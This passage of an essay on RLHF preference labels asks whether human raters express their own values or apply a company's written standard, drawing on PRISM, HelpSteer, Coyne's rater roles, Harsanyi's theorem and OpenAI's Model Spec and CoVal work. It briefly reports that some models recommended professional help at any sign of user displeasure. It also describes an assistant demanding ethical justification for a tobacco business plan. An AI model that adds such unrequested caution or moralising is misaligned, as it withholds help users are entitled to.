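Chen and colleagues also estimated how much people vary in their preference for longer responses. The average weight on length was 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses, other things being equal. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings would still score longer responses higher for those participants.

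Information about individuals hardly helped predict their choices. A model of the average participant put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding personal information improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant improved it by 1.11. Most of what the researchers could predict was common to everyone, which could mean shared tastes or shared ideas about how a chatbot should behave. There may be more individual variation than they could detect, because the median participant had only six conversations.

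### What raters write about their choices

Some datasets include raters' reasons for their preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify these reasons. Qualities close to those in Nvidia's guidelines appeared in 90.1% of them, style in 5.9%, and similarity to the user's prompt, which the researchers class as sycophantic, in 1.4%. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked.

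Raters' written reasons may only show that they had learned what to write. When Zhang and colleagues read the responses themselves, they linked many disagreements in HelpSteer2 to length and formatting. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes the successor dataset, reports that raters who compared computer code mentioned complexity more often, and says this is probably because the guidelines stress readable code.

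This can happen even when raters are honest. In PRISM, the reasons participants gave for a choice were closely related to how they perceived the response (a standardised association of 0.55) and barely related to its measured features (0.03 or less). A person who prefers a response because it is long may sincerely describe it as informative.

### Extracting principles from the labels

Another approach ignores the stated reasons and looks for rules that reproduce the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) searches for a short list of principles $c$, a "constitution", that solves

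$$\max_{|c| \le n}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)$$

Here $p_o$ are the raters' choices, $p_M(c)$ are the choices a language model makes when it follows the list, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles. The method has five steps:

1. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices.
2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
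4. It tests how well each principle reproduces the original labels.
5. It drops those that do badly and returns the rest.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), whom *From Weights to Words* (2026) cites, worked on a related method for learning interpretable descriptions of preference data.

Extraction can reveal that a dataset rewards something nobody intended, such as long answers. But if most labels favour the cautious headache answer, such a method might return "choose the response that recommends seeing a professional" regardless of why the raters chose it.

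Comparing datasets would be more informative. Anthropic's instructions to raters mention expert advice, but PRISM's do not. If a principle about expert advice predicted choices in Anthropic's data but not in PRISM, the instructions would be a likely cause. The prompts and raters also differ, so researchers would need to compare answers to similar questions.

Requesters can also ask raters for principles directly. For OpenAI's CoVal dataset, Hitzig and colleagues had participants rate and write criteria for a good response to each prompt. Scores based on these criteria predicted individual choices between new responses a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants also disagreed about the criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another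 called for relevant Islamic context.

Many of these criteria, such as staying neutral, describe how a chatbot should treat anyone. They are closer to what Bicchieri calls personal normative beliefs than to tastes.

### The data that companies keep private

Bai and colleagues hoped that releasing preference data would become standard practice among researchers working on safe AI. Several groups have since released theirs, but most of the data behind the leading commercial models remains unpublished. Analyses of PRISM or HelpSteer2 therefore can't show what the labels behind those models record.

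CoVal is only a partial exception, because participants' own values became institutional norms only after OpenAI had selected among them. The company turned participants' views into proposed changes to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It adopted some changes, deferred others and set some aside "based on principle or feasibility".

The leaked guides for rating ChatGPT that Cox described resemble HelpSteer2 more than PRISM, since contractors score responses against OpenAI's standard. If other companies work the same way, most commercial labels record how well a response met a written standard. But those guides cover one company's project, and nobody outside the companies can check how other projects work.

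## Whether raters should report their own values

Whether raters should report their own values depends on whether their job is to express their own preferences or to apply the company's standard. Suppose a rater picks a cautious answer to a question about headaches because it meets the company's standard, even though they prefer a different answer. That label is misleading only if the company needed to know the rater's own preference.

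Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, raters answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Under the evidence model, raters give the designers new information, either a fact or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, raters have a right to decide because they represent the public, so the designers have a reason to comply even when they think the raters are wrong.

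A lone rater has no such authority. Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population, and if the company agrees to give their decisions that force. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask about the headache answers | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
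|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which one would the company choose? | Compare them with the designers' own labels or with each other | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this advice safe? | Compare raters with each other | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this too blunt? | Use neither comparison | Keep the share who gave each answer |
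| Authority | A random, representative group | How cautious should a chatbot be about minor symptoms? | Use neither comparison | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority vote |

Raters' own values matter most in the last two rows. A representative sample can show what a community thinks when its members report their own views. Members of a panel with authority can also vote according to their own values, though they might vote for what they think is best for everyone rather than for the answer they would like to receive.

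Coyne thinks raters should play different roles for different labels. A chatbot's tone is mostly up to the company, because the chatbot is its product. Whether a medication dose is correct is a question of fact, and whether a word is offensive depends on community standards. He would give the public authority over whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a question of fact, but refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

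By this reasoning, the headache comparison involves several questions. Clinicians could judge whether the blunt answer is safe, and the company could decide how warm it should sound. It is harder to say who should decide how much risk a chatbot should accept to spare people needless appointments. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. Someone still has to decide how much each quality counts, and he accepts that this raises the same question about roles.

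### Which roles can be mixed

Coyne calls mixing authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". Raters can't speak for the public if the company hires them because they agree with it and overrules them when they don't. In the earlier example of an entry test, screening cut the share of raters who preferred blunt answers from 40% to 2%, so the company couldn't present the raters who passed as a cross-section of the public.

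Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because raters can't follow both the designers' idea of harm and an independent one when the two differ. They don't conflict when the designers aim to match someone else's judgment. For example, if a company wants whatever its users find helpful, raters serve the company by reporting what users find helpful.

Authority and evidence are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

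Instructions can also leave the rater's role unspecified. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard. Coyne expects such wording to produce a mix of labels, some reflecting the company's views and others the rater's own or their community's. He suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

Coyne's most serious charge is that developers may describe their raters as independent judges or as representatives of the public while keeping the decisions for themselves. For example, a company might write a rule favoring cautious medical answers, hire raters who accept it, correct those who don't, and then announce that people prefer cautious answers. If the caution harms someone, the public seems to share the blame. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". He presents it as a risk of misdescribing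 the raters' role, and doesn't show that any company has done it deliberately.

A company also keeps much control when its raters judge freely. At one stage, Bai and colleagues found that many of Anthropic's models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and partly solved it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This was sensible, but the researchers, not the raters, decided how much each kind of judgment should count.

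### Whether InstructGPT's raters extended OpenAI's judgment

Coyne classifies the InstructGPT paper under extension, mainly because the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened raters for agreement with them.

The same paper also supports the reading that raters should report their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, quote its claim to align GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". OpenAI also checked whether raters who hadn't taken its entry test preferred InstructGPT. This check would make little sense if raters were only standing in for the researchers, since nobody had checked whether these raters agreed with them. It makes more sense as evidence of what other people like. The instruction to consider, in borderline cases, which output they would rather receive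 from a customer assistant also fits this reading better.

Coyne could reply that OpenAI aimed to please people like its customers, which would make this fall under his exception. But then it was odd to choose raters for their agreement with OpenAI's researchers. His classification seems right for the training labels, where the researchers wrote the rules and settled the hard cases, but it fits the final evaluation less well.

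### A theorem in favour of own values

One formal argument for collecting people's own preferences comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and so do the AI's. Suppose also that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of how good each person finds them:

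$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, U_i(x)$$

Here $U_i(x)$ is how good person $i$ finds outcome $x$, and $w_i$ is the weight that person gets. A developer who accepts the theorem needs to know each person's $U_i$, which a label doesn't provide if the rater only applied the company's guideline.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person should get. He argued separately that the weights should be equal, but a developer who pools labels gives more weight to people who label more. The 20 or so people who produced most of Anthropic's early data had about four times the influence of all the other raters combined. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs, but people disagree about, for example, how often a mild headache is serious.

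Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject this approach, add that people can report a kind of preference that doesn't suit the developer's purpose. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but the same users might think that authors should be able to refuse permission. To learn what users think is right, the developer would need to ask a different question.

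### The case for applying a standard

A judge who thinks a parking fine is too high still has to impose it. Doing so isn't dishonest, and drivers could fairly complain if the fine depended on which judge heard their case. Raters can likewise apply a standard well without sharing it.

In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Helping with the plan complies with the Spec, while insisting on an ethical justification violates it. A rater who hates the tobacco industry may sincerely prefer the answer that raises the ethical questions. If raters followed their own values here, whether the user got help or a demand for justification would depend on which raters OpenAI had hired.

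Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that most raters already apply some standard. When a developer asks which response is more harmless or follows the instructions better, the rater makes a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment about how good the response is in that respect, not how much they would like to receive it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a model can learn an approximate standard from such labels, and that it is a mistake to describe this, as people usually do, as alignment with human preferences. They base their view of what raters do on the questions developers ask. That view fits HelpSteer2 well, but not Community Alignment, whose raters were told to give their personal opinion.

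In their view, the standard should depend on the AI's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what people want. It helps them make informed choices when the options are hard to compare, respects their values, and refuses to harm others. A rater who used this ideal would ask whether each headache answer helps the person decide what to do. The rater's own preference for short answers wouldn't matter, although the assistant would still have to learn what each user likes.

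People can also read a published standard and argue with it, which they can't do with the average taste of a few dozen anonymous raters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public target helps people tell whether some behaviour is a bug or a feature. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a commentary on the first version of the Model Spec, welcomed the fact that outsiders would "know what to attempt to change".

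Coyne also argues that when raters only extend the designers' judgment, the company remains responsible for the result. If raters have independent standing, the company can say it had good reason not to interfere, and it may become unclear who is responsible for any harm.

### Who agreed to the standard

Raters lack some of the safeguards that apply to judges. A judge applies laws passed by a legislature, usually gives reasons in public and can be reversed on appeal. A rater applies a company's rules, which may be confidential, and the chatbot's eventual users had no say in them.

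Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want the people affected to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, rather than accept whatever standard a company writes. They think people will agree on norms more easily than on how to rank every outcome. Where negotiation is impractical, they would accept norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This is risky because a company that has to imagine the agreement may well imagine one that suits it. Another difficulty, according to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), is that approaches based on contracts or constitutions bring in more people's values without explicitly dealing with how those values change.

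Asking the existing raters for their own values wouldn't supply the missing consent. OpenAI's 40 or so contractors and Anthropic's 20 most active raters were not representative of the public, and nobody had authorised them to speak for it. If they had ignored their instructions and rated by their own values, those values would have replaced the ones chosen by the people who wrote the instructions, who were also a small unelected group.

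Even a representative pool of raters can produce unjust results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice a form of discrimination, a model trained on their pooled judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm. But somebody has to decide who those people are and justify that decision.

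D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, treat RLHF as a hybrid of surveys and content moderation. Developers collect, filter and combine people's judgments, as in a survey, and the result determines which outputs a model may produce, as in content moderation. They examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards (documents about a model's testing and risks) and product documentation from 2017 onwards, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters.

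D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that RLHF falls short of established standards for surveys. Developers don't adequately establish whether their questions measure what they are meant to measure or whose views the raters represent, and they have similar problems with how they combine and interpret the answers. When the researchers treat RLHF as content moderation, they find that it embeds its rules so deeply in the model that outsiders can hardly examine them. They therefore call for much stronger transparency standards. Their analysis covers only what OpenAI has disclosed, so the company may have handled some of these problems better in private.

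Raters treated as survey respondents should give their own answers without being told the right one, while raters treated as moderators should follow clear rules. For the headache labels, the survey standard would require the company to publish who the raters were and exactly what it asked them. The moderation standard would require it to publish the rule about caution and let people challenge it. A company that tells raters to be cautious and then cites their labels as public opinion fails the survey standard, even if the raters worked carefully.

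Some developers have been open about whose definitions they use. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation to chatbot data. One of its prescriptive examples is Google's LaMDA, whose raters judged safety by objectives Google derived from its own AI principles.

### Written principles and AI raters

In Anthropic's constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a language model takes over much of the raters' work. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and developers train it on the rewrites. A model can also use the principles to compare answers, which replaces human preference labels.

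At that stage there is no human rater whose view could get lost, so the dispute is about the people who write the principles. Coyne regards their choice as extension, because the principles are usually specific enough to reflect some of the designers' preferences. When the model applies a principle, it also draws on what it learned from human writing about what the words mean. Coyne treats this as a kind of evidence, perhaps about community standards. He often finds a mixture of extension and evidence incoherent in ordinary RLHF, but here the designers choose the principles and the model interprets them, so nobody has to follow two standards at once.

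Earlier raters may still have an influence, however. OpenAI built an AI system to rank answers by the Model Spec and told it simply to apply the document. The company acknowledges that the underlying model had been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec. If earlier raters rewarded caution because a guideline required it, an AI rater might still take "helpful" to mean "cautious" even after the company dropped the guideline.

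A grading rubric also has to favour some values over others. *Helpful or Safe?* examined 500 random pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model scored the answers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's choices 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time. The paper concludes that the labels encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not a universal measure of quality. Since 45.2% is only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, the labels seem largely unrelated to this scorer's safety scores rather than strongly opposed to them.

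The most recent revision of OpenAI's Model Spec leaves more to judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets limits on how developers and users can direct its models.

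Broad values such as "care" leave more room for interpretation by whoever applies them, human or AI, though examples can narrow it. OpenAI wrote in March that the examples in its Model Spec usually involve hard prompts near an important decision boundary. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. He otherwise considers the new Spec similar to the old one, both philosophically and in practice.

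Outsiders also can't learn from the Spec exactly what raters are told. OpenAI says the document isn't a complete record of its training methods or of every internal policy distinction, so a rater's guide could contain an unpublished rule about headaches.

### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also ask the public to help write the document. In a variation called collective constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative picks the principles, and the AI extends that group's judgment instead of the designers'. Coyne thinks this probably combines authority with evidence, the mixture he finds most plausible.

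OpenAI tried a more limited version with the roughly 1,000 people whose rankings make up its CoVal dataset. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about a third lived in the United States and that all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts but didn't comment on the Model Spec itself. OpenAI compared their personal rankings of the answers with those of its AI ranker.

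People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, guessing would have produced 50%, so agreement was substantial but far from unanimous. The figure may also overstate how much people agree with the Spec, because the ranker had also learned from human preferences. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

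Researchers and AI systems then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company warned that it would be less likely to change its highest-level rules. It had a reasonable argument for keeping the final say, because participants judged one conversation at a time. Someone who sees no harm in a single persuasive political message may not have considered the effect of a chatbot writing millions of them.

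In Coyne's terms, the participants were a source of evidence rather than an authority, because nothing bound OpenAI to follow them. The company was fairly open about this and listed legitimacy among its concerns. It also acknowledged that it never showed participants the final proposals, so it may have misread what they wanted. To give participants some authority, OpenAI could have let them vote on the proposed wording and promised in advance to adopt the result on questions where it saw no serious safety risk.
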